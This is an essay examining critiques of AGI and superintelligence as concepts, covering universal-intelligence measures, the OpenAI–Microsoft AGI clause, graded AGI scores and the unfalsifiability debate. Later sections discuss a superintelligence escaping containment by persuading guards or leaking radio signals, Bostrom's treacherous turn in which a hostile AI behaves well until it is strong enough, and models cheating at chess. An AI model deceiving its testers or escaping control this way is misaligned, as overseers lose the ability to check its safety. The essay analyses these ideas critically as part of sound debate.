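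No agent can score more than 1, because it cannot earn more than 1 in any environment and the weights of all the environments add up to 1 at most. Legg and Hutter ensure the weights stay within this limit by using programs none of which is the beginning of another. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, in a later version of the measure, no agent can score exactly 1 or exactly 0, because one environment always gives full reward, another never gives any, and both have some weight. An agent's score therefore could not keep doubling forever. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward and that no computer could run.

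The formula would give A and B a definite order. It also gives the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is only one of infinitely many environments. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score, since human brains are quite specialized, and wondered whether some machine-learning programs might score about as high as people.

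No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the universal intelligence measure exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating it and noted that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Even if the scale were perfectly objective, we could not easily use it to show that a machine had greatly surpassed humans.

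The weights also have little to do with how important a task is. Running a hospital takes a far longer description than guessing coin tosses, and an extra 1,000 bits of description would divide the hospital task's weight by a number with 302 digits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

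### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. One universal computer can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes any K by no more than that length. This is harmless for many purposes in complexity theory, but here K appears in an exponent, so a translation program of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, which is more than a million trillion trillion. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents ranked higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

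Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. They construct an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. A suitable reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

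A related construction can bring any computable agent's score as close to the maximum as one likes, even if the agent does nothing. In that case, the environment behaves normally until an agent does something, then gives zero reward forever. Hutter listed the measure as objective in 2007, but he and Leike later concluded that it was "entirely subjective". Choosing the reference machine amounts to choosing the weights, as in the example of A and B.

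A defender could object that these machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. In 2010 Markus Müller imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter translations more likely. He looked for a stable long-run probability for each machine, but no such probabilities exist. One could allow only machines with a short translation to and from some standard machine, but would still have to choose the standard. This rule also may not exclude the rigged machines, because in the second construction the translation is shorter when the favored behavior is simpler, and few behaviors are simpler than doing nothing.

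A single scale is still possible despite these results. Once someone fixes a reference machine, every agent has a definite score, so there are infinitely many single scales, but we lack a reason to prefer one of them. The proof also concerns the worst case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument depends on rival measures that are about equally plausible, and a machine designed to reward idleness does not provide one. If every simple reference machine ranked one system above another, it would hardly matter that none of them was uniquely correct. Legg and Hutter expected simple machines to give mostly consistent results for very capable agents, but this remains a conjecture.

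### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics have argued that universal intelligence is mathematically impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Suppose someone sees the digits 0, 0, 0, 0 and has to predict whether the next one is 0 or 1. Half of all possible sequences that start this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so either prediction is right half the time.

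In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, use this result to argue against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it had to divide that energy among infinitely many. They don't think people are general either, and point out that even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

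Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in another sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, but Hassabis's kind of generality doesn't provide a scale. If all universal computers can eventually compute the same things, they can't be ranked by what they can compute.

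Legg and Hutter point out that the theorems do not apply to universal intelligence, their measure, because it does not weight every environment equally. The real world is not an even sample of all possible problems either. Chollet notes that its physical laws make it a specialized environment, and he takes the theorems to mean that a learner has to start with assumptions about what it will find.

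So the theorems rule out a system that outperforms every other across all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to discover, but they allow a machine that beats people at everything people do. If they made it meaningless to call one mind more intelligent than another, it would also be meaningless to call a person more intelligent than a random guesser, because a person does no better than random guessing when every possible problem counts equally.

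The theorems do support Kelly's side on one point. Any ranking of systems has to give some problems more weight than others, because every system would tie if all problems counted equally.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up on generality and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any important task people do, and could also do useful things people can't. A machine that had learned those tasks would come very close to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

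## The case that AGI marks no milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if researchers put aside the problem of weights and agreed on a bar for AGI, nothing much would follow when a system cleared it. OpenAI had just released o3, a model that could search the web and run code while it reasoned, and the economist Tyler Cowen and others were calling it AGI. Skeptics usually answer such claims by pointing out that nobody agrees on a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true but misses the point, because if AGI were as momentous as people say, its arrival should be obvious.

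They argue that the concept of AGI is unhelpful and that a company's announcement of AGI, on any definition, would give businesses or governments no reason to act differently. They do not call AGI impossible, and they even say it "isn't crazy" to think o3 qualifies.

### The contrast with the atomic bomb

AI companies pursue AGI much as the Manhattan Project pursued a nuclear weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bomb made sense as a goal because nobody could doubt whether it had exploded, and because its effects were immediate. Its use helped to end the Second World War quickly and then changed relations between states for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. No level of capability has special significance, so there would be no clear moment of arrival to observe, and the economic effects would come slowly, as the technology spread.

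To show how undramatic reaching AGI could be, they imagine a future system with o3's design but much more competence. Asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat any person. It would outperform people at a wide variety of tasks, which is what many definitions of AGI require. But it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it, and it would probably fail badly at many real jobs. A company could truthfully announce it as AGI, but most employers would have no immediate reason to change anything.

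The comparison with the bomb also encourages the idea that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the knowledge spreads too quickly for that. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and they put Chinese developers at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A lead of a few months matters little if putting the technology to use takes decades. However, they note in a footnote that their essay does not analyze military AI. That is a large omission from an argument about nuclear weapons, because war is where a short lead could most plausibly be decisive.

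### Three families of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor group the many definitions of AGI by whether they are based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, or its behavior in controlled tests.

Their example of a definition by impact comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They agree that AI which did this would matter enormously. But they say the phrase describes the state of the world, not a property of a system, so testing for it in a laboratory would be a category error. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not allow this, so they conclude that AI cannot do the researcher's job, however capable it becomes.

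In Narayanan and Kapoor's own terms, though, this limits a system's power, not its capability. "Outperform" could mean "would outperform if allowed to try". *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper led by Meredith Ringel Morris, adopts this reading. It proposes judging a system's potential rather than its deployment, because legal and social obstacles are not facts about the system.

That answers the charge of a category error but leaves a practical difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor also raise. No laboratory can reproduce the messiness of real workplaces, so they think we won't know whether a system could automate real work until AI is in use everywhere. "Everywhere" seems too strong, because a hospital group could learn a good deal by giving a system to randomly chosen departments and comparing them with the rest, just as doctors learn about a drug from a trial before millions of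 people take it. But such a trial takes time, and its result might not carry over to a law firm or a building site.

Some definitions of AGI are based on a system's internal workings, such as whether it understands cause and effect, plans, and acquires skills as people do. These are hard to observe, so researchers have used behavior as a proxy, most famously in the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers then build systems that pass the test without having the internal workings it was supposed to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside because they are interested in AI's effects, and they expect uneven AI to transform society long before it resembles a person in every respect. Someone who wants to know whether a machine really thinks would have no reason to set them aside.

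The third family, by far the most common, relies on test performance. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defines parity between humans and machines in one of its questions by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But developers can raise scores on such exams without making a system more useful. Some older behavioral tests would be harder to game. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and the later "coffee test", which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. However, a system could fail these tests and still be capable enough to reorganize the world's laboratories.

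Some definitions belong to all three families. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, quotes one of the earliest, written by the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997. It defines AGI as systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A system might easily meet one of these conditions and fail another.

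Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect. AGI matters because of its presumed effects, but a definition that anyone could apply on the day of release has to refer to the system itself. The same system may have large or small effects depending on what people do with it, so nobody knows on that day how much it will matter.

Yet a loose link between properties and effects can be informative. Meteorologists grade hurricanes by wind speed, and officials order evacuations based on the grade, even though the damage also depends on where the storm lands and how well people have built their houses. But people have long experience of the damage that winds of a given speed do to a town, and much less experience of how AI systems with a given test score affect an industry.

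### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For nearly seven years, a great deal of money depended on the term "AGI". Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), begins with OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

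The charter's definition was too loose to settle when that had happened. The Information, cited by Willison, reported that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This defines AGI by its impact, and it has the fault that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because profits depend on customers and competitors as well as on the system. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's might never earn that much.

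The parties also had to settle who would judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide this, Fortune (2025) reported. Goldman cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI. The agreement OpenAI (2025) announced that October required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to its confidential research methods, but Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

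Six months later the companies changed the terms again. Under the amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and Microsoft's license runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI did not mention AGI in the announcement. Willison inferred that the AGI clause had been removed, and The Decoder reported its removal as fact. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

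While it lasted, the clause was a counterexample to the claim that nobody could act on a declaration of AGI. But the declaration would have had consequences only because two companies had agreed that it would, and they could have attached the same consequences to almost anything. Their later choices fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better, since they tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally fixed dates, which can be applied without a theory of intelligence. This is only modest evidence that the concept was unworkable, because Microsoft also had a commercial motive and might have wanted the clause gone even if everyone knew exactly what AGI was. Goldman reported in August 2025 that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was pushing to remove the clause.

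### An announcement of AGI

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI but left others to judge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, uses the wording in OpenAI's charter about economically valuable work. These standards differ because a system could be smarter than most people in conversation and still be too unreliable to do most of their jobs.

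When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He also suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point well, since even the person making the announcement left the question to be settled in hindsight.

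It did not settle the matter among researchers either. Two weeks later, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thought AGI had arrived years earlier, with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even though they were barely articulate. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, thought current systems did not yet qualify, because a truly intelligent one would learn much better from much less reading. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term, had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though it did them faster.

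Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this kind of disagreement. They suggested that people judging a new model have different domains in mind, and that the gap between general ability and useful work varies widely across domains. Musser's interviews point to another cause, since Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree about what generality requires, not about which jobs Astra can do.

Still, one tentative announcement about a disputed model is little evidence of what would happen if a system could do nearly all cognitive work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such a system would bring no sudden change either, but they base that claim on how past technologies spread, and the reaction to Astra doesn't test it.

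### What company leaders say about the term

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has both used the term AGI and disparaged it. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but in an interview published the same month, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* summarizes, he said AGI had become "a very sloppy term". That summer he told CNBC it was "not a super-useful term", and according to Windows Central he has also said that AGI may already have "whooshed by". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dislikes the term too and prefers "powerful AI".

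These remarks are poor evidence about the concept because the speakers have a lot at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies have enormous incentives to declare that some system is AGI, since investors have put money behind the promise. By contrast, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that Altman was avoiding the word to escape regulation, and compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

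Whatever his motives, Altman agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AGI is not a milestone, but disagrees with them about nearly everything else. In AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025), he says that the year in which someone declares AGI matters far less than a "shockingly smooth exponential" in capability, which he expects to continue for at least five years. On that view, the change over a decade is vast even though no single day is special, just as nobody can name the day Britain became industrial. So even if AGI is not a milestone, AI could still change the world quickly.

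### Vague words and graded scores

Most useful words have vague boundaries. Nobody can say on which day a child becomes an adult, but everyone can tell that a 5-year-old is a child and a 40-year-old is an adult. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a system that did every desk job better than the people who do it now clearly would be. Where a decision requires a sharp line, lawmakers can draw one, as they do when they set the voting age at 18.

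This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a term without a precise definition is meaningless, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say the lack of an agreed definition is a symptom of a deeper problem. "Adult" is useful because judgment, strength and independence tend to develop over the same few years, so one word predicts all of them. The improved o3 they imagine would play chess far better than a grandmaster but be unable to learn from the previous day's mistakes. An employer who knew that it counted as AGI would still not know which of its abilities to rely on.

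Graded schemes try to give the term more content. OpenAI's has five levels, and Altman admitted in the January 2025 interview that each of the five is what some people would call AGI. *Levels of AGI* separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. A general system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The paper placed the ChatGPT of 2023 one step below competent, as "emerging" AGI. The scheme makes the question easier to answer partly by giving up a single threshold, as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend.

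In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors went further in *A Definition of AGI* and proposed a score out of 100. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use a psychological theory of human mental abilities to divide cognition into ten areas, such as mathematics, reasoning on unfamiliar problems, vision and long-term memory storage. Each area is worth 10 points, and the tests resemble those that psychologists give to people.

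GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. The mathematics score rose from 4 points to the full 10, and the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage because they could not carry what they learned in one conversation into the next. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but their results show that the method can detect both fast progress and the complete lack of an ability.

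The total is less informative than the ten scores behind it. A system with full marks everywhere except memory storage would score 90 per cent even though, according to the paper, it would have a kind of amnesia. The total also depends on the choice to weight all ten areas equally. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine areas shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 44. A system with full marks in every area would score 100 per cent under any weights, so the paper's definition of AGI is firmer than its measure of how close a system is to meeting it.

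Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still repeat their original question of what anyone should do when a model reaches 100 per cent. The score measures a system's abilities, not how reliably an agent would work in a particular company or how much authority people would give it. An employer might learn more from the memory score alone, since an agent that forgets each day's instructions needs constant supervision.

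### Narrower thresholds

Some thresholds do lead people to act. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI determined that the model could reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, explains that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In response, OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman, by contrast, left it to users to decide whether the model was AGI.

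The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about AGI, but it also shows that a system's properties can be a reason to act before anyone has seen the system's effects. OpenAI acted without waiting to see what Astra would do to other people's networks. The "critical" level is useful because it names a specific ability that could cause a specific kind of harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow one such exception, for recursive self-improvement. Despite their doubts about it, they accept that it might produce some discontinuities in AI's effects even if most industries adopted AI slowly, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this threshold, since either AGI or recursive self-improvement could arrive long before the other.

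That is true of the weaker definitions, which the improved o3 might satisfy without being good at research. It is less clear for the strongest ones. If AGI means AI as capable as any human expert at every cognitive task, then AGI can do AI research by definition, whether or not a runaway process follows. But AI might reach expert level in research years before it mastered everything else. A government that waited for AGI in this strong sense before watching for automated AI research could be years late.

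## The charge that superintelligence is an unfalsifiable assumption of unlimited power

Other critics object that many arguments assume a superintelligence can do whatever their conclusions require. This is almost the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AGI might arrive and change very little. If someone suggests a way to contain or defeat such a system, believers answer that it would find a way around. The critics say that because this answer fits every obstacle equally well, it can't be based on knowledge of any of them, and that no observation could count against a claim defended this way.

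### An AI with the attributes of God

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski made the charge in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website, Idle Words, that shares its title with Bostrom's book. He called belief in superintelligence a religion whose followers plan to build their god. He said the AI they imagine is "omnipotent, omniscient", and either benevolent or a devil, depending on how carefully its makers programmed it. He also compared it to the genie of folklore, which can grant any wish but takes it so literally that people regret asking.

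Ceglowski gave examples of intelligence failing to get results. Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat emus troubling farmers. These examples show that the more intelligent side can lose a particular contest, but they offer less reassurance, because people wiped out the dodo without trying to.

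Ceglowski did not rule out superintelligence. He thought intelligence probably had some natural limit, but saw no reason to assume that people were near it. He said the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or 60,000 times as smart, and that nobody knew how to find out.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a related charge in September 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) said the post had drawn more than 150 million views. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it can be done. He called recursive self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging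 with technical details. Newport doubts the account of how a superintelligence would come to exist, whereas Ceglowski's doubts were mostly about what it could do.

In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport imagined someone giving a talk at a bioethics conference about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker expected a Tyrannosaurus. A safety researcher answered in the comments that the talk would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning one and nearly everyone thought they would eventually succeed. This is a good reason to plan for superintelligence, but it doesn't establish how strong the safeguards need to be.

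### When "it would find a way" is a bad argument

Suppose a critic suggests keeping a superintelligent system in a data center with no internet connection. A believer replies that it would persuade a guard to connect it. The critic removes the guards and limits the system to yes-or-no answers. The believer says it would make its circuits emit radio signals that a nearby device could pick up. When the critic adds metal shielding, the believer says it might discover unknown physics.

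Some writers do take that last step. The explainer *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible even for it?* describes the laws of physics as the only hard limit on such a system, then adds that the laws as we know them may be wrong, so the system might do things we now think impossible. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) respond similarly to the objection that developers mostly improve current AI by adding data, which doesn't seem likely to produce recursive self-improvement. They reply that "new possibilities could immediately create a self-improving system".

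The believer never said at the start what the system could do, and adds abilities to it as each new obstacle comes up. Some of the believer's replies are reasonable on their own, since con artists do talk their way past guards and computers do leak radio signals. But the only evidence for the later abilities is that the conclusion requires them.

The exchange also contains a logical slip, because even if there is a way around each obstacle, there may be no single plan that gets around all of them. For example, a burglar who can pick any lock in an hour still can't pick twenty before the police arrive.

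Security engineers rightly assume that attackers will find flaws, because that assumption leads them to design better defenses. But it doesn't predict that any particular attack will succeed. If nothing could ever stop a superintelligent system, there would be no point in choosing a sealed data center over an open one.

### Good behavior as evidence

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) also makes the comparison with religion. The paper replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, call the book's method "more theology than science" because the book develops elaborate theories about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist and supports them with abstract reasoning and parables.

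John Danaher, who is sympathetic to worries about AI, made a more exact comparison in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). A standard argument against the existence of God is that some suffering appears to serve no purpose. Skeptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so the fact that suffering looks pointless doesn't show that it is. Danaher found the same reasoning in Bostrom's "treacherous turn". Critics had suggested testing an AI in a closed environment before releasing it. Bostrom answered that a hostile AI would behave well until it was too strong for human opposition to matter, so good behavior in a test would not show that an AI was safe.

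Danaher pointed out that a system able to hide its intelligence might already exist. Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, for example, might be concealing what it can do. He thought that either this reasoning is absurd and needs revising, or it is sound and people should shut down AI research altogether. He suspected that the debate had "an absurdly low modal standard", meaning that people treated mere possibilities as serious risks. He also noted that nobody supposes a superintelligence to be maximally powerful, as God is, so his comparison with God concerns our inability to read such a mind more than the extent of its power.

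Bostrom's reply makes the belief that an AI is hostile immune to evidence from testing only if a hostile AI would hide perfectly. Suppose a new system has a 50 per cent chance of being secretly hostile, and that a hostile system would fail 20 per cent of tests while a safe one would fail none. If the system passes one test, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 44 per cent. After it passes ten independent tests, the chance is about 10 per cent. But if a hostile system would recognize every test and always behave, the chance would still be 50 per cent after a thousand passes. Bostrom allowed that there might be a brief period before an AI realized that it needed to hide, though he thought it might quickly hide the evidence.

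### Predicting the winner without the moves

Defenders of the concept say that one can predict what a superior opponent will achieve without knowing how. Yudkowsky gave the standard version of this argument in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He could not guess Garry Kasparov's moves, and would have made the same guesses for a lesser grandmaster. Yet he could predict that if Kasparov played that grandmaster, the game would end in a winning position for Kasparov. This is a "testable, falsifiable prediction", because a vast number of other final positions would refute it. Similarly, a visitor being driven through an unfamiliar city by a friend can predict that they will reach the airport, even if the visitor can't predict any of the turns.

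The claim "it would win, but I can't say how" can be testable, and can even include numbers. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* gives the chess engine Stockfish 14 a rating of 3549 and Magnus Carlsen a rating of 2853. Under the chess rating system, the weaker player's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings. Here the difference is 696, so Carlsen's expected share is about 1.8 per cent. If he took 30 points from 100 games, we would have good reason to think the ratings were wrong.

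A player doesn't need to be perfect to win, either. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* notes that the chess program Stockfish easily beats people even though it misjudges some drawn positions that they understand. But the stronger player's advantage depends on what each side starts with. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that another chess program, AlphaZero, was superhuman only in even contests, and values a pawn at about 200 rating points. By that rough rule, giving up four pawns would erase AlphaZero's lead over Carlsen.

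Yudkowsky's examples work because he knows a good deal about the people in them. Kasparov wants to win, the friend wants to reach the airport, and both have a record of doing so. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares reason the same way about a conflict between humanity and AI, for which there is no such record. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, says that the chapter on this conflict, "We'd Lose", deals with the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, so they don't simply ignore limits. But they also write, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that if a superintelligence tries to kill us "it will succeed".

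The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, says the book's strongest claim is that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, and that its other assumptions needed a better defense. The claim looks strong partly because much of it follows from the definition of superintelligence. If a system is better than all of humanity at strategy, persuasion and engineering, and also has enough resources, it's hard to see how people would win. The uncertainty is then mostly about whether anyone will build such a system and what resources it will have, and the chess analogy doesn't help settle either question.

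### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Some writers who take superintelligence seriously have tried to work out what it could not do. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that the main purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan accordingly, and that exponential gains in cognition need not bring matching gains in results. Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, used chaos theory to show that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. Some uncertainty always remains, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, even small uncertainties grow exponentially.

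AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* uses the example of a ball bouncing between three fixed disks. The ball follows simple geometric rules, but each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about its position by about 5. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom grows to the width of a disk, and predictions beyond that point are worthless.

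Better instruments help very little. Someone who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimeter would lose track of it after 3 or 4 bounces, and an instrument a million times more precise would add only 8 or 9 bounces. To predict 24 bounces, the initial uncertainty would have to be thousands of times smaller than a proton. AI Impacts argues that more thinking does not solve this problem, because the missing information isn't available to anyone.

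This rules out some abilities people attribute to superintelligence, such as foreseeing exactly how a long chain of chaotic events will turn out. It rules out less than it might seem to. AI Impacts notes that one can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system. In a discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that good players keep control by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. AI Impacts says that human behavior might also be controllable even if it is unpredictable. For example, a prison warden can be fairly sure where a prisoner will be next March without predicting what the prisoner will do.

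### Hard problems and missing facts

Computational complexity, or how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, sets another limit. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no method that always finds them quickly. If they are right, Raye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, this holds for every possible reasoner, and many practical scheduling and planning problems get exponentially harder as they grow.

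Suppose that each extra yes-or-no decision in a plan doubles the time needed to find the best plan. A machine a million times faster could then handle only about 20 more decisions, since doubling 20 times multiplies the work by about a million. Often this doesn't matter, because a good plan is nearly as useful as the best. A delivery company, for example, only needs shorter routes than its competitors. But a nearly correct decryption key is useless. An intruder might steal the key instead, but anyone who argues this is making a specific, checkable claim about how well people guard their keys.

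Some facts also can't be discovered by thought alone. Ceglowski gives the example of the alchemists, who were more careful experimenters than their reputation suggests. They failed to discover that chemical reactions conserve mass because their equipment was not precise enough to account for the gases that some reactions produced. Reasoning could not have replaced the missing measurements, although a very good alchemist might have built better equipment.

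Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed to find the right explanation for something. Testing 1,024 equally likely explanations one at a time takes about 512 experiments on average, but 10 are enough if each experiment eliminates half of the remaining explanations. No experimenter, however intelligent, can average fewer than 10, because a yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities. If each experiment is a clinical trial lasting years, running 10 one after another still takes decades.

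### What anyone can test in advance

Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory should make predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and that without such predictions it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof.

Researchers can turn some claims about superintelligence into predictions of this kind. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some AI models cheated when researchers set them to play chess against Stockfish. Researchers can therefore replace "it would find another way" with a measure of how often a given model gets around a given obstacle, and see whether that rate rises as models improve. They can also train a model to hide a goal and ask a separate team to find it, which tests how well an AI is likely to hide its goals in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

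The claim that superintelligence would transform the world almost immediately is also testable, as long as we say in advance what would count as superintelligence. In 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that AGI or superintelligence was "certainly here" and yet the world was much the same. If superintelligence is indeed here, the lack of a transformation is strong evidence against the claim. Believers can reply that current systems don't yet meet Bostrom's definition, but they can't keep making the definition stricter each time a system meets it.

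Other claims cannot be tested until a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can overpower humanity and a time after, and say that engineers can test their safety methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second. No experiment on a weaker system can prove that a method will work on a stronger one. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the division is so sharp. They expect a long middle period in which AI, like Microsoft, is hard to shut off but unable to take over the world. Events in the near future could settle that disagreement. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book listed what will happen before the first superhuman system as one of three questions they had not settled.

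A claim that nobody can safely test in advance may still be well founded. Ceglowski opened his talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. They could not safely test this, so they calculated the answer, and they trusted it because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well from other evidence. We have no comparably tested theory of how very capable AI systems behave, which is an equally good reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster and confident forecasts of safety.

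### The skeptics' own claims

Newport writes that superintelligence, if it's possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away". He doesn't list the innovations or give a date, so it is hard to say what progress would prove him wrong. The safety researcher who replied to his earlier essay asked him whether he thought superintelligence was impossible or just more than 20 years away. Newport wouldn't need to predict anything if he were only criticizing other people's arguments, but he also states flatly that OpenAI and Anthropic are not able to create superintelligent AI, which is a prediction.

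He made a more testable claim in the earlier essay, where he wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. That claim is clearly out of date. By September 2026, he was describing AI agents as a common technology that millions of software developers used every day with minimal issues.

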